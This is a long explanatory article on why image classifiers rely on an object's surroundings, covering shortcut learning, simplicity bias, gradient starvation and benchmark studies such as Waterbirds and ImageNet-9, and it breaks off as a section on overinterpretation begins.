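# How image classifiers are fooled by changing an object's surroundings

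## What an image classifier learns and what an adversary can change

An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "stop sign". The label with the highest score is the program's answer. Biologists use classifiers to sort photographs of wildlife, and carmakers use them to recognise road signs.

An image's label refers to one object in it, such as a cow. The rest of the image is the object's surroundings, which might include grass, sky, a fence or a second animal. Classifiers often use these surroundings as evidence for the label because they are good evidence in most photographs. Someone who controls the scene can therefore cause a wrong answer by changing the surroundings without changing the cow.

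### Training and testing

Almost every classifier in use today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Nobody writes down the rule for recognising a cow. Engineers collect images, people label them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps so as to shrink a single number, the loss. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one, and for n training images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ the loss is

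L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of image i. An image adds about 0.01 to the sum when that probability is 0.99, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The only data in the formula are pixels and labels, and no term marks which pixels belong to the cow. Any property of the image that helps lower the loss can therefore become a cue, meaning a property that the model uses as evidence for a label. Grass can become a cue as easily as horns can.

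Before training, the engineers set aside a random part of the collection. Afterwards they measure how often the model labels these held-out images correctly. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that recognises cows by the grass around them, because a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts. If the photographers found their cows in pastures, the held-out images also show cows in pastures.

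If one rule classifies images by the animal and another by the grass, their scores on a held-out test set can differ by no more than the share of images on which they give different answers. If they disagree on one image in a hundred, their scores are within one percentage point of each other, and an engineer cannot tell from a score of 97% which rule the classifier uses.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They placed a star or a moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels and made 2,000 training images of each. The star was always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moon was always in the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, reached 100% accuracy on these images and also classified new images with the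 same layout. When the team placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to classify the images by the position of the shape.

A rule about shape and a rule about location fit all 4,000 training images equally well. People expect the classifier to learn the rule about shape because they sort objects by shape themselves, but nothing in the data reflects that expectation. An object's location is not exactly the same as its surroundings, but the same argument applies if the classifier relies on grass instead of a corner.

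The team also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture. This network averaged each filter's response over the canvas, which removed most of the information about position before the final decision. It scored 100% wherever the shapes were placed. However, the moons in the dataset are smaller than the stars, so the network could have passed the position test by counting white pixels. Only a test with shapes of varying size would expose such a rule.

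Geirhos and colleagues use the example to arrange decision rules, the mappings from image to label that a model might end up with, in four nested sets:

- All possible rules, including useless ones. A model could answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does.
- Rules that get the training images right. Some of them overfit, which means that they fail on held-out images from the same source. A rule that stored the 4,000 pictures one by one would do this.
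- Rules that also get the held-out images right. Going by shape, going by location and counting white pixels all qualify.
- The intended solution, which keeps working when position, size or scenery changes.

A shortcut is a rule that does well on the held-out test but fails when conditions change. To expose one, people have to test the classifier on images that differ systematically from the training images, and decide beforehand which differences should not matter. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

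A change of conditions, such as scattering the stars, is called a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A shortcut breaks under such a shift because it relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the object what it is. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, but a cow can also stand on a ferry.

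### The tank legend and some documented cases

For decades teachers have illustrated this with a story about tanks. In the story, the army had researchers train a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did perfectly on held-out photographs but no better than chance on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that the tanks had been photographed on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

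The experiment probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), an essay with many later additions, collected versions of the story and found that they disagree on almost everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, whether the camera was in the air or on the ground, and whether the telltale cue was cloud, shadow, time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. He found no report of the experiment behind any of them. The earliest printed version in the collection, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, calls the story a "legend" and gives no source, as Jeff Kaufman also noted in *Detecting Tanks*. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells the story without calling it a legend.

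Branwen's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at that time. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and a related 1962 report describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the image. The Army then classified the final reports, so the team could not publish its results. The AI Incident Database still lists the story as an incident, under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, with Branwen's debunking attached as a report.

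Real cases are better evidence. In one, Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. They photographed one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced it most showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

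In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured a less extreme case. They used pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. They trained a classifier on pictures from some of the places, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine places absent from the training data. It mislabelled 19.06% of the images from familiar places and 41.04% of those from new ones, although the region and its species were the same.

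It is harder to say how much of that is due to the background. When the team cropped the images to a box around the animal and trained again, the two errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, which halved the gap in percentage points. But cropping also enlarges small animals, and the contents of the box still differ between locations in lighting, viewing angle and type of camera. The experiment shows that good scores at the old locations did not carry over to new ones, but it does not isolate the background as the cause.

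Branwen accepts such cases but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. Modern training sets draw on many photographers and places, engineers routinely vary brightness and colour during training, and classifiers usually lose some accuracy on a new dataset without collapsing. Geirhos and colleagues held that shortcuts do not disappear even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A larger and more varied collection removes patterns that come from one photographer working on one cloudy day, but it still links cows with grass because cows do spend their time there. Branwen's reassurance is also limited to conditions that arise by themselves. Branwen worries more about inputs designed to fool a model, because the model can work flawlessly until it receives one.

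### What the adversary changes, knows and wants

An adversary here is someone who alters a model's input or training data to cause an error. They can change five things, which require different kinds of access.

| What changes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Before the camera fires | Black and white patches on a road sign |
| The surroundings | Before the camera fires | Sand under the cow instead of grass, or an umbrella next to it |
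| The light | Before the camera fires | A coloured lamp or a shadow across the scene |
| The image file | After the camera fires | Altered pixel values, often too slight for a person to notice |
| The training data | Before or during training | Extra pictures in which one background always goes with one label |

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong while a person still gets it right. The definition requires the person to be right because a classifier is not at fault for missing a cow hidden behind a wall. An adversarial background is the special case in which the object stays unchanged and the error comes from surroundings that the adversary has chosen or computed. The change can be obvious to a person. Replacing a pasture with a beach changes most of the pixels in the picture, but everyone still recognises the cow.

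*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), distinguishes two extremes in how much an adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input would raise the score of a wrong label. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how a model holds up against the strongest adversary. In a black-box attack, the adversary can at most submit images and read the labels or scores. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the adversary may know the network's design but not its parameters. An adversary can also compute an attack on a different model that they can inspect and hope it works on the target.

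An adversary who changes an object's surroundings can use everyday knowledge that doesn't depend on access to the model. Anyone who has looked at photographs can guess that pictures of cows mostly show grass, and can act on that guess without querying the classifier. The guess may be wrong for a particular classifier, so it would need to be tested.

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and interpreting it also requires knowing the adversary's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the particular wrong label that the adversary chose in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, so 40% on a targeted attack can be a stronger result than 60% on an untargeted one.

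### A cow on a beach, by accident and by design

Beery and colleagues open their paper with three photographs of cows and the five labels that Clarifai, a commercial service, ranked highest for each. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third photograph, also taken by the water, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Cows do sometimes walk on beaches, and nobody arranged these scenes to fool the classifier. Three pictures tested on one service in 2018 illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it is.

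NIST's taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes such ordinary inaccuracy. The same weakness in the model may be behind both, but the risk differs. Suppose a classifier recognises a certain cow against 95 of 100 possible backgrounds. If each background is equally likely to appear, the classifier errs 5% of the time. An adversary who can try all 100 and keep one that works can fool it every time. An adversary who picks backgrounds at random, without learning from failures, still has about a 64% chance of causing at least one error in twenty tries. Average accuracy over natural scenes is therefore not a useful guide to how often someone who chooses the scene can fool the classifier.

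Researchers usually reason about the underlying association using the example of cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures and most photographs of camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Later retellings present this as an experimental result, much as happened with the tanks. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for example, credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. The classifier they trained actually sorted wildlife of the American Southwest, and they used their cow photographs to test Clarifai.

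Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from several environments, in the first of which 80% of the cows stand on green pasture. Because this is a thought experiment, the proportions can be set freely, unlike those in camera-trap pictures. The percentage can vary between environments while the animals' shapes stay the same, and a definite percentage lets one calculate how much a classifier gains by relying on the colour of the ground.

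## Why training turns surroundings into evidence

With Arjovsky and colleagues' cows and camels, one can calculate what the ground is worth as evidence. Let an image consist of an object o and a background b, and let "cow" and "camel" be the only labels. Suppose also that object and background are independent given the label. Among pictures of cows, the look of the animal then tells nothing about the ground under it, and the same goes for camels. Bayes' rule gives

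log [P(cow | o, b) / P(camel | o, b)] = log [P(cow) / P(camel)] + log [p(o | cow) / p(o | camel)] + log [p(b | cow) / p(b | camel)]

The left side is the log-odds of "cow". The right side starts with the prior log-odds, which depend on how common the two animals are in the collection. The other two terms are log-likelihood ratios. The object's ratio compares how often cows and camels look like this, and the background's ratio compares how often they stand on this kind of ground. Because the terms are added, strong evidence from the background can outweigh weak evidence from the object.

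### A blurred camel on grass

Suppose the two animals are equally common, so the prior term is zero, and 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand. Grass is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely behind a cow as behind a camel. If a blurred shape on grass is five times as likely to come from a camel as from a cow, the odds are 19 to 5 in favour of "cow", a probability of 79%. If the picture is sharp and the shape is 50 times as likely to come from a camel, the odds are 50 to 19 in favour of "camel", or 72%. An empty pasture contains no object evidence, so the formula gives "cow" a probability of 95%. Real networks make this kind of mistake too. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network might label a green, hilly landscape without any animals a "herd of grazing sheep".

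"Cow" is the best available answer for the blurred camel, because 79% of the pictures with that shape on grass show cows. If every picture were this blurred, a classifier that used only the ground would be right 95% of the time. One that used only the animal would be right 83% of the time, so it would make more than three times as many mistakes.

Background cues can lower the ordinary test loss even when the label depends on the object alone. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression on inputs with an object part and a background part, where the labels depended only on the object and some noise. To measure reliance on the background, they kept it but replaced the object with an unrelated one, such as a truck in place of a boat on water, and calculated how far the model's output still varied with the original label. Plain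 linear regression showed no reliance on average. But engineers usually add a penalty on large parameters, because it often lowers the error on new data. With the penalty, reliance appeared, and the penalty strength that gave the lowest ordinary test loss lay in a range where a stronger penalty increased reliance. Tuning a model on held-out images from the same source may therefore make it rely more on the background. The proofs cover linear models and Gaussian data, though experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agreed with them.

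The calculation changes if an adversary swaps grass for sand and sand for grass in a fraction q of the pictures of each animal. Grass then appears behind 0.95 − 0.9q of the cows and 0.05 + 0.9q of the camels.

| Share of backgrounds swapped (q) | What grass is worth as evidence | Probability that the blurred animal on grass is a cow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 to 1 for cow | 79% |
| 5% | 9.5 to 1 for cow | 66% |
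| 13% | 5 to 1 for cow | 50% |
| 25% | 2.6 to 1 for cow | 35% |
| 50% | nothing | 17% |
| 100% | 19 to 1 for camel | 1% |

When q is above about 13%, the blurred shape should outweigh the grass. But a classifier trained on ordinary pictures still treats grass as 19-to-1 evidence for a cow, so it gives "cow" 79% confidence in every row. If all the pictures were blurred, this classifier would be right 95% of the time with ordinary backgrounds, but only 5% of the time if an adversary swapped them all. A rule that used only the animal would be right 83% of the time in both cases.

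Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, apply similar reasoning to vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. They argue that when the part of the image containing the object provides weak evidence, expectations from the rest of the scene determine the model's answer. In one example, GPT-5 failed to recognise a prominent train in an office. A person would see the train immediately, so the evidence must have been weak only for the model.

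The cow on the beach was also easy to see. By the arithmetic above, a classifier should still recognize a clearly visible animal when the background changes, so networks either extract less evidence from the animal than people do or give the background too much weight. Theorists have found several ways training could cause this. They all involve gradient descent, the usual procedure for lowering the loss in small steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of images.

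### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what networks learn when a simple cue and a complex cue both predict the label. They defined a cue as simpler if it needs fewer cuts along its scale to reach its best possible accuracy. If a cue is a number that is positive for every cow and negative for every camel, one cut separates the classes. If cows and camels alternate in five bands along the scale, separating them takes four.

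For a version with images, the team stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. They trained four standard convolutional networks on these images and then shuffled one half at a time. Shuffling the digits left the networks' scores unrelated to the label, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed the scores. The networks had learned nothing usable about the vehicles, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to learn from. In a synthetic dataset, a single one-cut cue made networks ignore 249 five-band cues.

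Shah and colleagues show how this happens in the smallest case for which they have a proof. The first cue is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second cue is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. Early in training, every image pushes the weight on the first cue in the same direction, while the pushes on the second cue's weight from images at −1 and at +1 largely cancel. The first cue's weight grows until the network classifies the images correctly by a safe margin. At that point the loss they used is zero, so the weights stop changing. Shah and colleagues proved that the first cue's weight ends up larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The second cue's weight barely moves from its random starting value.

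So far the networks lose no accuracy on ordinary data, because both cues are perfect. The team then made the simple cue right only 95% of the time and kept several seven-band cues that were always right. Fully connected networks still used only the simple cue, although the log-odds formula would give a perfect cue unlimited weight. They scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over four training settings, but reached 100% without the simple cue.

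These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues hypothesized that misleading cues in real photographs are also simple. This is plausible for grass, because a single weighted sum of pixels gives a picture's average greenness but can't capture a cow's outline. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work used such semi-synthetic images because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias toward simple features for networks with one hidden layer.

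Two papers from 2025 indicate that the bias also depends on how networks are trained. *The Rich and the Simple* compares SGD with Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, on a task with a simple, partly reliable cue and a complex, fully reliable one. Networks trained with Adam were more accurate and learned more of the complex cue. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that networks rely less on misleading cues when the steps are large. It attributes this to images that contradict the cue, which cause large errors and therefore large updates that undo part of the reliance. Neither change to training removes the bias in general. Shah and colleagues had also varied the optimiser and found the same extreme reliance on the simple cue in their data.

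### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy loss also gives a network less incentive to learn an object's shape once it can classify most images by their surroundings. For each image, the gradient at the network's output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. In the cows and camels example, p starts at about 0.5 for every image. Once the network has learned to rely on the ground, with the right degree of confidence, p is 0.95 for the 95% of images with the usual ground and 0.05 for the rest. For a cue that always agrees with the label, such as the animal's shape, the average gradient has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of its starting value. If the ground matched the label in 99.9% of images, the average would fall to about 0.002, leaving almost no gradient for learning what a cow looks like.

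Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their analysis, cues that appear often within a class slow down the learning of cues that appear rarely. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to cues of different strength. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical position. After the team shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to fit between the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, the Adam optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

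They also proved a general version. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two cues, roughly how easily a change in the parameters moves the output along each of them, and let z₂* be the fully trained network's response to the weaker cue. If s₁² > s₂² and the cues overlap in the training images, then

dz₂*/ds₁² < 0

Strengthening the strong cue therefore weakens the network's response to the weak one. The proof assumes two classes, two cues and a linearised network, an approximation for very wide networks in which the output changes in proportion to the parameters.

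If starvation causes the problem, preventing it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this by penalising large output scores, which stops the network from becoming very confident from one cue. On Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a misleading tint, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. The team used the test images to help choose the settings, so the 68.4% figure is optimistic. They also note that starvation can be useful, because a network that skips weak cues is less likely to overfit when new images contain the same strong cue.

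Newer theory supports the mechanism. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that misleading cues are learned faster early in training, again for a linearised network. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) dropped the linearisation and analysed ordinary SGD on a two-layer network. Their label depends on whether two of the input's bits differ, so neither bit is informative alone. A third bit agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the inputs. They proved that the weight on this third bit grows exponentially fast, after which the network classifies most inputs correctly by a wide margin and hardly learns the real rule. Accuracy approaches 100% where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn the real rule if there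 were no shortcut.

However, the proof needs λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger, so that exceptions almost disappear. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule, though it keeps the shortcut too. This fits the arithmetic above, where a ground that is right 95% of the time still leaves about a fifth of the original push. Yet the networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the perfect cues when the simple one failed 5% of the time. A likely reason is that Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, while LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new data at every step. The networks trained on the fixed set got at least 98% of it right, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, which then no longer added to the push.

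### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) argued in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that simplicity can't fully explain why classifiers use the background. They found that classifiers relied on it even in tasks where a linear rule on the object predicts the label perfectly and the background is only partly reliable.

This is puzzling because the problem does not appear in a very small version of the task. Let the animal's shape be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let the ground be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Given enough time, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 in the right direction. That classifier has a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on ground, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass,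 because the few cows on sand must also score at least 1.

In real pictures, cows differ from each other, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs larger weights the more pictures it has to fit. They suspect that larger collections contain more hard cases, but leave this unexplained. It makes a mixed strategy attractive. The classifier can use the ground for the majority of images, and then it needs the animal's shape only to fit the small minority with the unusual ground, which takes much smaller weights than fitting everything by shape. They call the difference a geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by shape, divided by the size needed to fit all images by shape, then the weight on the ground satisfies

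1 − 2√r ≤ w(ground) ≤ 1/r − 1

Changing grass to sand lowers a cow's score by twice this weight. If r is below 1/16, the weight exceeds 0.5, and the change flips any image that had the minimum score of 1. As the ground stops predicting the label, r approaches 1 and the upper bound on the weight goes to zero. The lower bound is uninformative once r reaches 1/4, so for a wide range of cases the theorem does not determine how much the classifier relies on the ground.

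A statistical skew arises because all real training stops early. In the small version with shape and ground, all images affect the weights about equally at first. If a share p of them have the usual ground, the ground's weight grows at a rate of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.9 for the cows and camels, against 1 for the shape. Gradient descent should later remove the ground's weight, but by then the classifier gets the images right, so they barely change the weights. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ground's contribution, relative to the shape's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the contribution left after a thousand steps takes a million steps. Their upper bound also contains the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which for the cows and camels is ln 19, the log-likelihood ratio of grass.

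To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers copied the images with the usual cue until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new shapes to fit, so they don't change the geometry of the data. Networks trained on the set with copies were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, both for digits and for small photographs. In another experiment, most of the cat and dog pictures had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and label. When all the test pictures were green, a network lost at least about 20% of its accuracy. The researchers traced this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

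Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the background when neither skew is present. They expect further causes in deep networks and harder tasks, and conclude that no single mechanism explains the failures.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Engineers can try to remove the imbalance by giving rare images more weight. If cows on sand have the same total weight as cows on grass, and likewise for camels, grass is not evidence for either animal, as in the table's row for 50%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this works for small models but fails for large, overparameterised ones, which have more parameters than they need to get every training image right.

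The team used Waterbirds, which shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the misleading cue is gender, since few of the men are blond. The team measured worst-group error, which is the error on the combination of label and cue where the model does worst. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while large networks that fitted all the training images exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the large ones had at least 42.4%. Average error fell with model size on both datasets, so someone who checked only the average would have picked a large model.

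Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it can only reduce their heavily weighted loss by learning a rule that covers them. A large model can fit any leftover image through its accidental details, and training tends to end at the solution with the smallest weights, which is the one that memorises the fewest images. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures of cows and camels, 500 show the animal on the unusual ground, and a model that classifies by the ground has to memorise those 500. If all the animals are blurred, a model that classifies by the animal has to memorise one picture in six, about 1,670, so training tends to favour the ground. If the animals are sharp, it has to memorise only about 200, so training tends to favour the animal. Extra weight on the exceptions does not change these numbers, because a model that already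 fits every image ends up at the same max-margin classifier with or without it.

In simulations, larger models did worse on the exceptions only when the majority was big enough and the misleading cue was clear enough compared with the real one. The matching theorem gives large models a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but it assumes about 2,000 ordinary images for every exception. If this explanation is right, deleting ordinary images should help where reweighting does not, and it did. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Bombari and Mondelli's later analysis is consistent with this explanation. They proved that a type of overparameterised model behaves like a linear model with an added penalty on its parameters, and in their linear analysis this penalty caused the reliance on the misleading cue.

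These results do not show that larger models always depend more on the surroundings. The networks are small by current standards. A strong penalty on the parameters also reduced the harm from increasing model size, and on Waterbirds it seemed to reverse the trend. The effect of size appeared only with reweighting. With ordinary training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, while the average error fell as low as 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds.

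## How much image classifiers depend on backgrounds

The theory explains why a classifier might rely on the grass, but not how many mistakes this causes in real photographs. Researchers measure that by editing photographs. They can remove the object and check whether the classifier still gives the right label, remove the background and check whether it still recognises the object, or place the object on a background from another picture. These tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

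### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made all of these edits to one set of photographs. They started from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. They merged 370 of the classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. The team located each object by the box that annotators had drawn around it, or by an algorithm that traces its outline, and made these versions:

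| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Background only, black | Black box | Unchanged |
| Background only, tiled | Box covered with repeated strips of the background | Unchanged |
| No object | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Object only | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-random | Unchanged | From an image of a randomly chosen class |
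| Mixed-next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class on the list |

Xiao and colleagues did not use a neural network to fill the holes left by cutting out objects, because it might have learned that insects sit on flowers and filled the hole in a flower picture with an insect.

Classifiers trained only on pictures with the objects removed got 40–50% of the test images right, against 11% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from the holes where the objects were, since a black box still shows how large the object was. A classifier trained only on objects without backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only pictures.

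This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but a classifier trained on ordinary pictures may not learn to use it. Five classifiers trained on ordinary pictures from a larger version of ImageNet-9 did, scoring 42–46% on the tiled backgrounds. Five others, trained on all of ImageNet, scored only 12–21%.

The team measured how much a wrong background lowers accuracy by comparing results on the mixed-same and mixed-random pictures. Accuracy was 13–22 points lower on the mixed-random pictures for classifiers trained on the larger version of ImageNet-9, and 6–14 points lower for those trained on ImageNet. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference mostly excludes the effects of editing flaws, such as rough edges and traces of the old background.

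For all five ImageNet classifiers, pasting the object onto a matching background lowered accuracy more than switching from a matching background to a random one. The classifier with the smallest gap scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on mixed-same and 76.3% on mixed-random. Of its 20-point drop, 14 points appeared while the background still matched the class, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the background's effect.

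The ImageNet classifiers might depend less on backgrounds because they have to tell similar breeds and species apart, often against similar scenery. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more training images of the same classes hardly changed it. Training on mixed-random pictures nearly closed the gap. The team could not explain why ordinary ImageNet training helps.

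Xiao and colleagues also compared the results for each image across the different versions. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-9 labeled about 35% of the images correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. They describe these images as requiring their background. That term is slightly strong, because most of the new backgrounds came from images of another class and all of the new pictures involved pasting, either of which could have caused errors. The share depends on the classifier. The strongest one trained on the larger dataset got 97.6% of the originals and 78.0% of the mixed-random pictures right, so its share must be between 19.6% and 22%.

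All these figures are averages over backgrounds that were not chosen to cause errors. When Xiao and colleagues searched for misleading backgrounds, they found one for 87.5% of the objects.

### Better models use the background more and depend on it less

Xiao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds, but later in the paper they write that such models are also better at exploiting them. Both can be true because a classifier combines evidence from the object and the background. Suppose an older network gets 5-to-1 evidence for the right label from an animal but 6-to-1 evidence against it from a misleading background, so it gets the picture wrong. A newer network might get 10-to-1 evidence against the right label from the same background but 40-to-1 evidence for it from the animal. It would then favor the right label by 4 to 1, even though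 it is better than the older network at guessing from the background alone.

The results for the classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet-9 fit this account. From the weakest classifier to the strongest, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 41.5% to 45.7%, while the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds fell from 22 to 13 points.

However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when a model makes fewer errors of any kind. The weakest classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the mixed-same pictures and 45.8% of the mixed-random ones, 1.9 times as many. The strongest mislabelled 9% and 22%, 2.4 times as many. The strongest classifier makes fewer errors caused by backgrounds, but they are a larger share of its total errors.

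The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Cropping the pictures halved the percentage-point gap in error between old and new locations, but the ratio of error at new locations to error at old ones rose from 2.15 to 2.4.

More pictures from the same cameras did not solve the problem. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% when training used a quarter of the available images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a species needed about 20 times as many training pictures to reach the same error at new locations as at familiar ones. Networks that located animals by drawing a box around them did better. Their error rose by about 30% at new locations, against 115% for the classifier, though the two errors were measured differently. *WildIng* (2026) pairs the same pictures with images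 from the Serengeti to study how well wildlife models transfer between regions.

### Rare combinations in Waterbirds

Random backgrounds show how a classifier does when the scenery carries no information about the object. In most real datasets, though, objects usually appear in typical surroundings, with a few exceptions, and a classifier can do badly on those exceptions while its average accuracy stays high. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to measure this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

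The team reports the size of the full training set, 4,795 images, and of its smallest group. The 95% split gives the approximate sizes of the other groups.

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

A standard network, ResNet-50, learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the group it classified worst. The average is so high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so mislabelling 40% of them would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

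The difference was much larger early in training. After a single pass through the training images, average accuracy was already 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. This fits the theories that networks learn the background cue first. Further training raised worst-group accuracy, but the network must have memorised some of the rare training images, since it scored perfectly on them and less well on new ones.

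Waterbirds was designed to be an extreme case. Its "land" backgrounds are all forest, the dataset is small, and every picture is a composite. It shows how large the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can be, but doesn't establish the typical gap.

### Correct answers from a few pixels

A classifier can also get the right answer from parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer. They repeatedly blanked the pixels that mattered least to the classifier's confidence until only a few were left.

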